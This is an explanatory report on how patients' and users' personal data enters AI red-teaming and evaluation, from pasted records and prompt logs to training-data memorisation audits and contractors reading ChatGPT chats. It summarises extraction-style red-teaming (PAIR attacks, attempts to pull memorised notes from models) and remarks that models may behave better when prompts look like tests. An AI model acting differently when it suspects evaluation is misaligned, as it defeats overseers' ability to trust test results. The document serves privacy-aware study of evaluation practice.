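# Handling Sensitive Personal Data in AI Red-Teaming and Evaluation

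## What is an AI red-teaming exercise, and where does personal data enter it?

AI red-teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system fail or misbehave so that its faults can be found. A tester might try to get a medical chatbot to recommend a dangerous drug, or a legal chatbot to invent a court ruling. The practice began in military planning, and computer security specialists adapted it before AI companies did (Zhang, Suh and colleagues, *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, 2025). OpenAI has used outside red-teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025). Testers invent much of what they type, but some of it describes a real patient, client or user, who may not know about the test.

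The entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines the practice as organised testing to find "flaws and vulnerabilities" in an AI system. Testers often work under controlled conditions and with the developer. A 2023 US executive order gave the same definition and listed what red teams look for, including discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and openings for misuse.

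Evaluation is the wider term, covering any structured test of an AI system, including red-teaming, benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) and sessions in which people rate a model's answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes tests both before and after a system's release, and after release a company also has its users' conversations to test with. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, objects to calling all of this red-teaming, because red-teaming is only one phase of a longer process. That seems right, although automated attack tools have made red-teaming harder to distinguish from other evaluation, as *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out. The label matters little to the person whose details are in the test, since a benchmark can store them just as an attack can.

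### Who takes part

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 exercises and methods. The testers ranged from crowdworkers to licensed professionals, and sessions lasted from thirty minutes to two weeks. In some exercises the testers only write prompts, while in others separate people write prompts, judge the answers and report the results.

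Zhang and colleagues sort human testers by pay, expertise and relationship to the organiser. Developers hire some specialists directly, such as doctors and security analysts. Outsourcing firms supply contractors, and platforms such as MTurk and Prolific supply gig workers paid per task. Unpaid volunteers often take part at public events where, as *Reality Check* (2025) describes, ordinary people attack a system under controlled conditions. These differences affect privacy because a hospital doctor may already have a right to read a patient's file and has a professional duty to keep it confidential, while a gig worker who rates the chatbot's answer to the same case normally has no such right or duty.

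Red-teaming is increasingly automated. One AI model can write attacks on another, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes current best practice as a mix of automated and manual attacks. Models also grade answers. *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (Feier, Kocaman and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical exercise in which three clinicians wrote the scenarios and OpenAI's GPT-5 gave each answer a first score. Human reviewers then checked every high-risk item, every disagreement and a sample of the routine items.

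### One patient's record

The following example uses an invented patient, Anna Berg. She is 34 and teaches at a primary school in the small town of Harwick. She has acute intermittent porphyria, a rare inherited disorder in which some common medicines can trigger attacks of severe pain and sometimes confusion or hallucinations. Her hospital file contains her name, record number, age, job, town, diagnosis and admission dates, along with a nurse's remark that she has not told her school about the illness.

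Her name and record number are direct identifiers. *De-Identifying Government Datasets* (Garfinkel, Near and colleagues, 2023), a NIST guide, defines a direct identifier as an attribute that alone can identify one person "within a specific operational context". The context matters because her record number means nothing to a stranger, but a hospital clerk can look it up in seconds. Her age, job, town, diagnosis and admission dates are quasi-identifiers, which point to her only in combination with other information. For example, Harwick probably has only one 34-year-old teacher with porphyria.

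De-identification means removing or replacing identifiers so that a record no longer readily points to a person. Pseudonymisation is a form of de-identification in which a code replaces the identifiers and someone can still link the code back to the person. Re-identification means working out whom a de-identified record describes.

| Version of the record | What a reader sees | Who could connect it to her |
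|---|---|---|
| Original | Anna Berg, no. 558213, 34, primary school teacher, Harwick, porphyria | Any reader |
| Pseudonymised | Patient K-17, 34, primary school teacher, Harwick, porphyria; the hospital keeps a list that matches K-17 to her name | Whoever holds the list, and anyone who recognises the details |
| De-identified, with no list | Woman in her thirties, works with children, porphyria | Someone who already knows a good deal about her |
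| Anonymous | Nothing that anyone could trace to her, whatever other data they had | Nobody |

The last row describes an ideal more than it describes real files. Garfinkel and colleagues recommend avoiding the word "anonymization" because nobody can know what other data exists. In their example, a list of medical test results omits names but shows the room and time of each visit. A second list with rooms, times and names would reveal whose results they are. The *De-Identification Handbook* from IHE, which works on health data standards, likewise calls absolute anonymisation "often impractical".

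The vocabulary also varies between jurisdictions. IHE notes that the European Data Protection Board uses "pseudonymisation" more broadly than NIST does, to cover the treatment of quasi-identifiers such as age as well as names. A European and an American team can therefore both promise "pseudonymised" test data and mean different things. This is separate from the question of which legal categories each team must apply.

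### Where the copies go

The file starts in the hospital's record system, where staff who treat her can read it. Suppose a doctor there agrees to help test whether a medical chatbot will suggest an unsafe drug to a patient with porphyria. The doctor copies a page of the file into a working document, deletes the name and record number, and keeps the rest because it makes the question realistic. If the document is on a shared drive, the whole test team now has a copy.

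She then pastes the text into a prompt, the input a model responds to. The provider, the company that runs the model, receives a copy. If the team works through a contractor's testing website, the contractor may receive one too. Some teams can avoid this sharing. In *The PIEE Cycle*, a red-teaming method from the Mayo Clinic, Trabilsy, Prabha and colleagues (2025) ran their sample scenarios on open-source models in a research sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. This keeps the text away from an outside provider as long as the hospital controls the sandbox.

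Red-teaming usually involves more than one prompt. Trabilsy and colleagues include a technique called PAIR, in which an attacking model uses its chat history of earlier attempts and replies to write a better attack. If the teacher's case is part of the attack, each new attempt may repeat her details. Both the attacking model and the model under test process those details, and different companies may run the two models.

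Each of these exchanges can end up in a prompt log, a stored copy of what someone sent to a model and the model's response. The testers need their own log to reproduce a failure. The provider may also keep one, for a period that depends on the product and the contract. Anyone with access to either log, including engineers who had no part in the exercise, can read about the teacher.

The case and the chatbot's answer then go to a grader. A human rater needs to see both, because nobody can judge whether a drug is safe without knowing the patient's condition. An automated grader needs the same context, so the provider of the grading model receives it too. Feier and colleagues tested eleven models, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In an exercise like theirs, a single real case would reach several companies within an afternoon.

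If the chatbot fails badly, the case may become an example in the findings report, which goes to the developer's managers and perhaps to the hospital's. Parts of the report may also become public. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), developers summarise the findings of in-house and outside testers in system cards, which are public documents that describe a model and its risks. A summary such as "the model recommended a contraindicated drug" reveals nothing about the teacher, but including the full prompt in an appendix would disclose the teacher's details to every reader.

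The team may also publish its prompts as a dataset so that others can repeat the test. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) compares the major datasets of this kind by size, design, and how they were generated and annotated. Once someone downloads a published dataset, the publisher has no practical way to get that copy back.

Finally, red-teaming prompts can end up in a training set. In adversarial training, developers build inputs that make a model fail and then train it to handle them, so they have reason to keep a prompt that exposed a fault. They can also use prompts to train the attacking tools. One practitioner interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) wanted experts from many fields to contribute problems as seed data for automated red-teaming. Material can also enter training data by accident. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "data contamination"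 for benchmark questions that appear in the training data of the models they later test. A trained model can sometimes repeat passages from its training data, although it does not store text the way a log does.

Few exercises include all of these steps. Still, the hospital can delete only the source file and perhaps the doctor's working document, while people who never treated the teacher hold all the later copies.

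### Four ways in

Pasting in a record is the most obvious way for personal data to enter an exercise, and it reproduces the data most exactly. The pasted text includes any details the tester failed to notice, such as a date in a footer or a nurse's remark about a school. The tester or software can at least check the text before it leaves the organization, though software misses some identifiers.

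A doctor can also retell the case from memory: "I once had a young teacher with porphyria who was desperate for something to help her sleep." No file leaves the hospital, so a system that monitors exported records would not detect it. The retelling probably has fewer details and some errors, but people tend to remember whatever was unusual about a patient. Both routes yield a real case, meaning one that comes from an actual person's record, matter or conversation, or from a professional's memory of it. A synthetic case describes no actual person, and a composite case mixes or alters details from several real ones. Published methods do not always make clear which kind was used. Trabilsy and colleagues, for example, built their scenarios "using patient cases", which could mean records, memories or composites.

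A user's stored conversation can bring personal data into an exercise without any professional's involvement. The teacher might ask a chatbot late one night whether a sleeping pill is safe for her, and mention her job and her worry about losing it. If the company later replays that conversation to test a newer model, her own words become test material. Her account may link the conversation to her name even if the text does not. She may also have written about other people who never used the chatbot. Researchers outside the companies can work with such material too. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) lists among its data LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations that researchers must request access to.

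Finally, the model can produce personal data even when the tester has entered no real personal data. It may repeat something from its training text or, if it is connected to a hospital database, quote a patient's notes. Feier and colleagues observe that guidance from health and standards bodies consistently warns of models revealing sensitive data. Removing personal data from the prompts does not prevent this. Some red-teamers deliberately try to provoke such leaks, and when they succeed, their logs contain a new copy of the leaked data.

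### What makes data sensitive

Sensitive personal data is information about an identifiable person that could do serious harm if exposed. Health, sexual, legal and financial details are the usual examples, but the harm depends on who finds out. For example, a teacher's doctor already knows her diagnosis, but it could matter very much if her head teacher learned of it.

Exposure is a harm even if nothing follows from it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines privacy as a person's right to control how others access or process data about them, and the teacher loses that control as soon as a stranger reads her file. Exposure may also lead to stigma. Parents who learn that her attacks can involve hallucinations may stop trusting her with their children, however well her treatment works. She could then lose her job or fail to get another. Garfinkel and colleagues include discrimination,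 embarrassment before family members and lost chances of employment or housing among the consequences of re-identification. They suggest estimating the worst case for an individual by considering what would happen if the original, unaltered data got out.

Their estimate leaves out the wider damage to trust. The teacher told the nurse about her school in confidence. If she finds the remark in a test dataset, she may say less at her next appointment, and a porphyria patient who leaves out a symptom or a medicine puts herself in danger. Clients who stop confiding in their lawyers and patients who hold back from their counsellors face a similar problem. Garfinkel and colleagues warn that research can suffer in the same way, because people who lose faith that their data will be protected may withhold it or give false answers.

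### Why hard cases are easier to recognise

Red-teamers look for failures, and a routine case, such as a healthy adult with a cold, is unlikely to produce one. Trabilsy and colleagues chose ethically sensitive or safety-critical decisions for their scenarios, which is sensible when time is limited. But a case is often hard for a model because it involves an unusual diagnosis or an awkward combination of circumstances, and these are quasi-identifiers.

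Some made-up but plausible numbers show how quickly these details narrow down who the record could describe. Suppose one person in 100,000 has the teacher's illness, in a country of 60 million. That gives 600 patients, about 300 of them women. If one person in 80 is 34 years old, fewer than four of those women are her age. If one in 50 people teaches in a school, the expected number of 34-year-old women teachers with the illness is 0.075. The calculation treats the traits as independent, which is not quite true, but the conclusion would barely change if the result were several times too high or too low. A reader who knows one such woman can be fairly sure that the record is about her, even with the name and the town removed.

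Garfinkel and colleagues point out that a characteristic that makes someone vulnerable may also make them stand out in a dataset. Their example is a pregnant, unemployed veteran, who is far easier to identify among the residents of one Maryland county than among all residents of North America.

A tester can often change some of the details. The teacher could become a 41-year-old shop assistant without changing which sleeping pill is safe. The porphyria has to stay, because without it there is nothing to test. If the doctor instead wants to know whether the chatbot would advise the patient to tell her employer, the job has to stay as well.

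## When do testers need real cases?

If a tester can change the teacher's age and job without spoiling the test, the tester may not need the teacher's case at all. A doctor who knows porphyria could invent a patient, so using a real case makes sense only when it contains something the doctor could not have made up.

### What real records add

Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) argue in *MedHELM*, a collection of 35 medical benchmarks, that hospital records contain ambiguities, inconsistencies and shorthand that synthetic data cannot replicate. They cite an earlier review in which only 5% of evaluations used real records. Language models score about 99% on a standard set of medical exam questions, but those questions are tidier than a real doctor's note, which may still list a drug that the patient stopped taking a year ago.

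Real records also contain combinations that nobody would think to invent. People who invent a patient record tend to include what they already consider difficult, so their test can miss failures they do not expect.

Finally, a real patient's record shows what happened next, whereas the right answer for an invented patient is whatever the author decided. *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier studies that used real records. One tested models on 2,400 hospital cases. The other took 10,000 emergency visits and asked two GPT models whether to admit the patient, order a scan or give antibiotics. These models did worse than the physicians and were too cautious.

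### What invented cases add

A tester who invents a case controls every detail. If a chatbot offers a Black patient weaker pain relief than an otherwise identical white patient, the tester knows that race made the difference. The tester can also share the case freely and stage situations that nobody should stage with a real patient.

Some privacy tests don't need real patients' details. In *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026) wrote 81 requests that would breach US or European privacy rules if a model fulfilled them, some involving misdirected emails and others social media posts. The 15 models they tested breached privacy in 86% of the direct requests on average, and in 67% when told to follow the privacy rules. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. Real patients' details would have added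 nothing to this test, because it measured whether the models would detect the problem.

Invented material has its own errors, though. Pan and colleagues also used software to make exam questions harder, partly by adding plausible wrong answers. Two physicians checked 100 of those questions and accepted only 86% as valid.

### Three exercises with clinicians

*Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025) describes an event at Stanford University where 80 clinicians, students and technical specialists used both invented and remembered patients to try to make ChatGPT fail at medical tasks. They wrote 376 prompts. The researchers ran each one on three versions of ChatGPT from late 2023 and later on GPT-4o, producing 1,504 responses in total. Reviewers judged 20.1% of the responses inappropriate, meaning that they were unsafe,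 inaccurate or biased, or mishandled private information. The rate was highest for the oldest version, GPT-3.5, at 25.8%.

The organisers supplied newly written synthetic notes that imitated the abbreviations and clutter of real ones. These notes exposed some model faults that one might expect only real records to reveal. One note listed a C-section among the patient's operations, and the model stated that the patient had never been pregnant. Another used the abbreviation "SCDs" for compression devices that prevent blood clots, and the model concluded that the patient was not receiving them. A skilled author can therefore imitate at least some features of real notes, and Bedi and colleagues seem to go too far when they write that synthetic data cannot replicate them. Chang and colleagues report no matching test on real notes, so it is unclear how much the Stanford note writers missed.

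Participants could also write their own scenarios, and the clinicians used both real and hypothetical patient cases. The article does not sort the prompts by origin, so readers cannot tell which ones describe real people. For two of the three original versions, the prompts were entered through ChatGPT's ordinary user interface. A separate question is whether a doctor needs a patient's consent to use a remembered case this way.

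Some of the synthetic notes contained made-up protected health information (PHI), the US legal term for identifiable health information. No tested version of ChatGPT warned, in any response to those notes, that users should not give such information to a public chatbot. A doctor who typed in a real patient's details would probably have received no warning either.

The article's methods section mentions neither an ethics review nor an exemption from one. The organisers may have obtained one or the other, but readers cannot tell whether anyone outside the team considered the patients behind the prompts. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not include clinical ethicists when they reviewed the responses.

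The team published its prompts. Pan and colleagues later selected 131 that had reliably drawn false statements from older models and ran them on 15 newer ones, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If any of those prompts came from a doctor's memory of a patient, that patient's details may have reached several more companies.

A workshop at the 2024 Machine Learning for Healthcare conference relied even more on clinicians' experience. Balazadeh and colleagues divided 46 participants into 12 groups, each with at least one clinical expert. The groups asked a clinician to describe their daily work and then wrote prompts for realistic tasks. In about two hours they found 32 prompts that led a model to give a faulty answer. In one, GPT-4o recommended a knee replacement for a 79-year-old woman who probably had sciatica or another condition the operation would not help. The prompt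 had told the model to act as a joint surgeon, which may have steered it towards surgery. In another, a tester uploaded the same X-ray of a curved spine twice, labelled "before" and "after" an operation, and GPT-4o described a significant improvement.

Neither failure depended on the details of a particular patient. The X-ray presumably showed a real patient's spine, but any curved spine would have worked. The groups needed someone who knew how such patients present and which mistakes would hurt them. The organisers classed only one of the reported faults as a gap in knowledge about rare or highly complex disease. This is only weak evidence against the argument from rare combinations, because the session was short and many specialties were not represented.

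*Red Teaming for Generative AI, Report on a Copyright-Focused Exercise* (Wen, Nalawade and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston ran in November 2024. The 42 participants tried to extract restricted or copyrighted text from GPT4DFCI, the institute's internal tool built on OpenAI's models, and documented 156 attempts. Three of the four tasks involved books, news stories and scientific articles. The fourth used clinical notes from MIMIC-IV, a restricted-access research database of de-identified records from a Boston hospital.

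None of the attempts on clinical notes produced a verbatim copy. In 67% the tool reformatted the material, and in the other 33% it refused on privacy grounds. When testers deleted a patient's vital signs from a note and asked the tool to complete it, it supplied plausible values that did not match the real ones. These tests needed real notes, because a model cannot have memorised a note invented for the test, and the testers would have had no true values to compare with the tool's output.

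Still, the result is hard to interpret. Wen and colleagues chose texts they thought were likely to be in training data, but they did not establish that OpenAI's models had ever processed the MIMIC-IV notes. A model cannot repeat a text it has never processed, however weak its safeguards. The two famous novels in the test were much more likely to be in the training data, and 23% of the attempts on books recovered exact wording.

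### Why memorisation tests need real records

To find out whether a model has memorised patients' records, testers need to know which records it was trained on. The MIT-led study *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) tested EHRMamba2, a model that continues a patient's sequence of medical codes much as a chatbot continues a sentence. The researchers chose it partly because its developers had trained it on MIMIC-IV, so they could compare its output with the original records. The training data of other released models was private.

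The main difficulty is that a model may guess a diagnosis correctly from general medical knowledge rather than from a patient's training record. In the researchers' example, a model should suspect tuberculosis in a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough. It should not suggest tuberculosis for a 36-year-old with high blood pressure and knee pain merely because that patient's training record mentioned it, since this would reveal one person's history.

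Tonekaboni and colleagues took part of a patient's record, removed any codes directly related to a sensitive diagnosis, and had the model generate many possible continuations. They flagged the patient if the diagnosis appeared in more than 30% of the continuations. They flagged nobody when the model received only basic facts such as age and sex. When it received the first 50 codes of each record, they flagged 202 patients for a mental health condition, and 72% of those flags were correct.

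A correct flag does not by itself show memorisation. In one case, the record included a very low count of a type of immune cell, which made HIV a reasonable inference. In another, the model was given little more than a 48-year-old's history of falls and visit to an emergency department, yet it predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of the continuations. The researchers marked that case for further checks. An invented patient would have had no true diagnosis for the model to leak, so there would have been nothing to check.

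The risk from such leaks depends on how much an attacker must already know. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, argues that the risk is small if the attacker first needs a dozen of the patient's laboratory results, as Ouyang reports in *MIT scientists, including an IMES faculty member, investigate memorization risk*. An attacker who can already get that many results has little need for the model.

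A later study that Ghassemi co-wrote is less reassuring. Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, trained a language model on 378,035 identifiable notes from 26,948 patients of US family practices. They prompted it with a patient's name, date of birth, last visit date, doctor and clinic, details that an appointment reminder might contain. In 95.9% of cases, the model's output included passages copied word for word from that patient's notes. Harmless standard wording, such as section headings, made up 36% of the copied text.

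The researchers also compared patients in the training data with similar patients whose notes were not in it. They measured how well the model's output distinguished patients with a diagnosis from those without it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For patients in the training data, the model scored 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV, both about 0.3 higher than for the comparison patients, so most of its success came from memorization. These numbers probably overstate the danger from a typical medical model, because the team left names in the notes and trained only on patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis.

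This design required real patients and their names. The team accepted restrictions that the Stanford event does not appear to have had. Stanford's institutional review board, which reviews research on people, approved the study and waived consent. The notes stayed in a computing environment with controlled access, and the paper does not quote any patient's text.

Testers can invent some of the data they look for. In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) added a random label, A or B, to the end of each patient's record before training. Medical knowledge can't help a model predict a random label, so a model that does better than chance must have memorised something about the patient. On the same scale from 0.5 to 1, their model scored 0.549 for patients in its training data and 0.500 for others, which indicates weak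 memorisation. A second model, which they deliberately overtrained on only 1,000 patients, scored almost exactly 1, so the method can detect strong memorisation.

The labels reduce the need to extract anyone's diagnosis, but Stibbe and colleagues still had to attach them to the records of 228,508 real patients. They then had to train a new model with the labels in place, so a hospital could not use this method to check a model it has already bought.

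### Altered and composite cases

Many tests need realistic problems but not the exact people who had them. Wu, Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, began with 4,356 electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor had written to a specialist for advice. They picked 149 candidates, and physicians then added, removed and edited details such as exact ages, laboratory values, past illnesses and medicines. They aimed to keep the clinical problem while making sure the case matched no patient's record. Specialists reviewed the results, and 100 cases went into the benchmark.

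The models gave advice that could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of the altered cases, depending on the model, usually because the advice left out something important. Wu and colleagues found these failures without showing the models any patient's original record.

Altering cases has drawbacks, however. The team added information so that each case would make sense alone, and they acknowledge that this may have made the cases easier. In 61% of cases they adjusted the original specialist's recommendations or filled in missing details. This slightly weakens the argument from true outcomes, since the advice in a real record may need correction before it can serve as an answer key.

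Another result shows that details a doctor considers irrelevant can affect how a model performs. Specialists chose ten changes to each case that should not have affected the correct advice, such as an addition to the patient's medical history. Every model did worse on the changed versions. If the doctor disguises the teacher with porphyria as a shop assistant, the test may therefore become slightly harder or easier, even though the right sleeping pill stays the same. A sensible precaution is to write several disguised versions and check whether the failure appears in most of them.

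Each NOHARM case came from a single consultation. For a composite case, the doctor might take the illness from one patient, the job from a second and the family circumstances from a third, so that nobody fits the whole description. A clinician needs to check that the parts are compatible, because a dose that was safe for one patient may be dangerous with another's kidney disease. Mixing gives little protection when one part is very rare. If a hospital has treated only two people with porphyria, a case that blends their files can still be narrowed down to those two patients.

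Researchers can measure whether invented or altered material gives the same results as the original. In *Synthetic4Health*, Ren, Belkadi and colleagues (2025) hid some of the words in clinical letters, keeping the medical terms, and had language models fill the gaps. They concluded that the rewritten letters could replace real ones for training software to find medical terms. This is encouraging but narrow, since finding a drug's name in a letter is much easier than deciding whether the drug is safe. The method also preserves the diagnosis, which may be the detail that identifies the patient.

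Red-teamers would learn more from giving a chatbot both the original records and the disguised versions and counting the failures with each. The NOHARM results compare altered cases with further alterations of the same cases, so they do not settle whether those counts would differ.

When testers can't do without original records, they can at least restrict who receives them. Twelve of the 13 entirely new benchmarks in MedHELM use hospital records. Bedi and colleagues keep 14 of the full set of 35 benchmarks private and require approval for another seven. Their reasons for withholding data include protecting privacy and keeping test questions out of training data. Secrecy serves both aims here, but it makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

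### Tests on live use

Testers need live use to learn what people will ask a chatbot and what they will do with its answer, because old records cannot show either. Chang and colleagues mention a trial in which 197 Stanford clinicians worked with AI-drafted replies to their patients' messages and reported less strain. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested live use in a primary care clinic. AI companies have many more real cases in their users' chats, which contractors sometimes read.

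Real traffic is also attractive because a model may behave better when a prompt looks like a test than it would with an ordinary user. An invented patient with overly neat symptoms might look like a test, while a real user's rambling question probably would not. But in a live test, a person may act on a bad answer. Replaying a stored conversation to a new model avoids that danger, though it still exposes what the person wrote.

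### Choosing the least revealing material

Testers should start with an invented case and move to more revealing material only when they can name what the invented case lacks. "It would be more realistic" is too vague to justify opening a patient's file. The missing element should be something that could change the answer to the question under test, as in these examples:

| Question | Least revealing material that can answer it | Why less would not do |
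|---|---|---|
| Will the chatbot help someone disclose a diagnosis improperly? | Invented cases | They are enough, because nobody in the test needs to exist |
| Does it misread cluttered notes? | Invented notes in a realistic style, then altered real notes if needed | Authors may not think of every kind of clutter |
| Does its advice on difficult consultations leave out important steps? | Altered or composite cases | Authors may not think of the problems that doctors actually find difficult |
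| Does it predict what happened to patients? | De-identified records in a closed computing environment | An invented outcome would be the author's guess |
| Has it memorised its training records? | Those records and comparable ones from outside the training data, with names only if the test is about names | An invented patient has no record to leak |
| What do people do with its answers? | Live use by people who know about the test | Nobody has acted on the answers yet |

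By this rule, a doctor who wants to know whether a chatbot will recommend a dangerous sleeping pill does not need Anna Berg's file and can instead invent an adult with porphyria and insomnia. If the chatbot handles that patient safely, the doctor can make the case harder by adding other medicines, a vague description of the illness or a misleading abbreviation, still without using a real person's data.

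## Who reads real users' conversations when companies evaluate chatbots?

AI companies have less need than a hospital to invent test cases, because their users supply real ones. In September 2026, the news site 404 Media reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read and rate real ChatGPT conversations in an effort known internally as Project Lily. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) drew on leaked internal documents and prompts that users had written. Many of those users probably didn't know that a person might read their conversations.

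### How Project Lily works

Contractors see anything from a single prompt to a whole conversation. Miranda (2026) describes the steps they follow in *Tus conversaciones con ChatGPT no son privadas*. A contractor first reads the user's prompt and briefly summarizes what the person seems to want. The contractor then evaluates four answers, marking at least three passages in each and explaining why each passage works or fails. The contractor also gives each answer an overall score from 1 (unusable) to 7 (hardly needs improvement).

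One prompt therefore requires at least twelve marked passages, and the contractor has to read it closely. The contractor's summary is also new text about the user. If the teacher with porphyria had asked ChatGPT about sleeping pills, the summary might read: "She wants a sleep aid that is safe with her illness and is afraid of losing her job." OpenAI's privacy software processes the chat before the contractor writes the summary, so someone would have to check the summary separately.

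Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) reports that contractors mostly grade ChatGPT's manner. They look for stilted "AI-speak", condescension, emojis and sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them to please them. ChatGPT must not claim human experience, for example by starting a sentence with "as a chef". Contractors flag obvious mistakes but do not otherwise grade accuracy, and separate safety teams look for threats of harm or self-harm. One contractor called the work "very rote" and complained that the rules kept changing and often contradicted each other. Contractors reportedly earned more than $50 an hour.

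Contractors do not see usernames. OpenAI also runs each conversation through a model called Privacy Filter, which is supposed to remove personal information, but the company acknowledges that sensitive details sometimes get through. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) notes that, according to OpenAI's own description, the filter can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has limited context. Tech Times UK likewise reports that failures are more likely in short conversations.

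Above the prompt, contractors can see a summary of what ChatGPT has stored about the user, which may be more revealing than the username. It sometimes includes earlier uses of the chatbot and where the person may live. The teacher's single question about sleeping pills reveals little about her, but a summary built up over months might add that she teaches at a primary school and lives near Harwick. These quasi-identifiers could narrow several hundred patients down to her.

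Contractors presumably get the summary because ChatGPT uses its memories to tailor answers, and they cannot judge a tailored answer without knowing what it was tailored to. This is a reasonable argument for some prompts, but a poor one when the contractor is only checking whether an answer has too many emojis.

### What the privacy setting covers

OpenAI's permission to use these chats depends on a setting called "Improve the model for everyone", which is on by default for personal accounts on the Free, Plus and Pro plans, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. OpenAI does not train on content from business, education and health care workspaces unless the organisation agrees to share it. A doctor who asks about a patient through a hospital's ChatGPT for Healthcare workspace is therefore protected by default, but the same doctor using a free personal account is not.

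Users can turn the setting off without losing their chat history, but this does little to protect earlier conversations. OpenAI promises in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that it will not train on new conversations after a user opts out, but it makes no such promise about older ones. Deleting an old chat may not help either, because OpenAI exempts from deletion chats that it has already de-identified and separated from the user's account. That exemption could well cover chats that OpenAI has prepared for contractors, so a user who deleted one after reading about Project Lily may have acted too late.

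| What the user does | What OpenAI may still do |
|---|---|
| Leaves the setting on | Use the chats to improve its models, including by having people read them |
| Turns the setting off | Use older chats, since its promise covers only new ones |
| Turns it off, then rates an answer with a thumbs up or down | Use the entire conversation around that answer |
| Turns it off, then works in a Trusted Access session, a programme for sensitive work such as cybersecurity | Use content from that session in some cases |
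| Deletes a chat | Keep a copy that it has already de-identified, or one that it needs for security or legal reasons |
| Uses a temporary chat and does not save it | Keep a copy for a limited time for safety purposes, but not use it to improve its models |

The thumbs-down button is the easiest of these to overlook. Suppose the teacher has opted out, gets a bad answer about a sleeping pill, and clicks the button to warn OpenAI. She probably means to report only that answer, but OpenAI may now use the whole conversation, including what she wrote about her job.

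OpenAI says its staff and outside service providers may read user content to investigate abuse or a security incident, provide support, handle legal matters, or improve its models. Users can opt out only of the last of these. OpenAI says it limits access to people who need it, logs every access and trains the readers in privacy. It also asks users not to enter sensitive information that they "would not want reviewed or used".

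That request is hard to reconcile with how people use the product. In *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025), written while OpenAI was resisting the newspaper's demand for 20 million private conversations, the company said that people use ChatGPT for some of the most personal parts of their lives and called their data "among the most sensitive information in your digital life". Contractors bound by confidentiality are different from an opponent in a lawsuit, but the conversations are just as personal when contractors read them.

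### Did OpenAI tell its users?

Before publishing its report, 404 Media asked OpenAI where it told users that people might read their chats. According to Constantin, OpenAI did not answer, but pointed to a help page after the report appeared. Miranda writes that OpenAI had never explicitly said that people read the conversations.

Information about human review was publicly available. Beebom described OpenAI's use of human reviewers from "trusted service providers" in an article published when opting out still switched off chat history. Beebom complained that OpenAI did not mention these reviewers on ChatGPT's homepage, where users would notice.

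That narrower complaint seems right. OpenAI's March 2026 explanation of the opt-out describes how conversations train its models but does not mention human readers, and neither does the version in its help centre. A careful user could have read both, decided that training a model on their chats was harmless, and left the setting on. People may reasonably feel differently about a stranger reading a confession than about software processing it. It is also an open question whether a default setting can count as consent at all. Constantin argues that EU law required OpenAI to inform users when it collected their chats.

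Two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action in September 2026, alleging that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations were, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. They say that workers at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. That figure is an allegation, and it is much larger than one could infer from the number of contractors alone.

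### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Like OpenAI, Anthropic uses human review to improve its models, as it confirmed to 404 Media. It told the site that this applies to users who switch the relevant setting on, and that it removes account identifiers first, Constantin reports. If users do have to switch the setting on, this is a meaningful difference from OpenAI's default. Removing account identifiers is a limited safeguard, though, because it doesn't remove a name, workplace or illness that the user typed into the chat.

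Google tells users within its Gemini chatbot that people review some saved chats. The chats can still be revealing, but users learn about the reviewers before typing and can leave out details they want to keep private.

A Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company limits what contractors see and tells them how to handle any personal information they come across. On projects to personalise its AI, though, contractors may access certain personal information under Meta's privacy policies and AI terms. As with OpenAI's memory summaries, the reason is probably that the more a chatbot adapts its answers to a person, the more a human grader has to know about that person. Personalised products are therefore likely to make this problem worse.

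### Files from past jobs

Contractors can also supply sensitive material themselves. In January 2026 the news site TechCrunch reported, in *OpenAI is reportedly asking contractors to upload real work from past jobs*, that OpenAI wanted contractors to describe tasks from earlier jobs and upload the work they had produced. A company presentation reportedly asked for the actual file, not a summary, and accepted Word documents, PDFs, spreadsheets, slides, images and code repositories. OpenAI wanted the files as training data that might help its models automate office work, but a real task paired with a professional's finished work would serve equally well as a test.

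The contractors had to remove confidential and personally identifying details before uploading anything. OpenAI pointed them to a ChatGPT tool called "Superstar Scrubbing" to help with this. If that tool works like the rest of ChatGPT, contractors have to give it the original file, so OpenAI's systems still receive the unredacted version.

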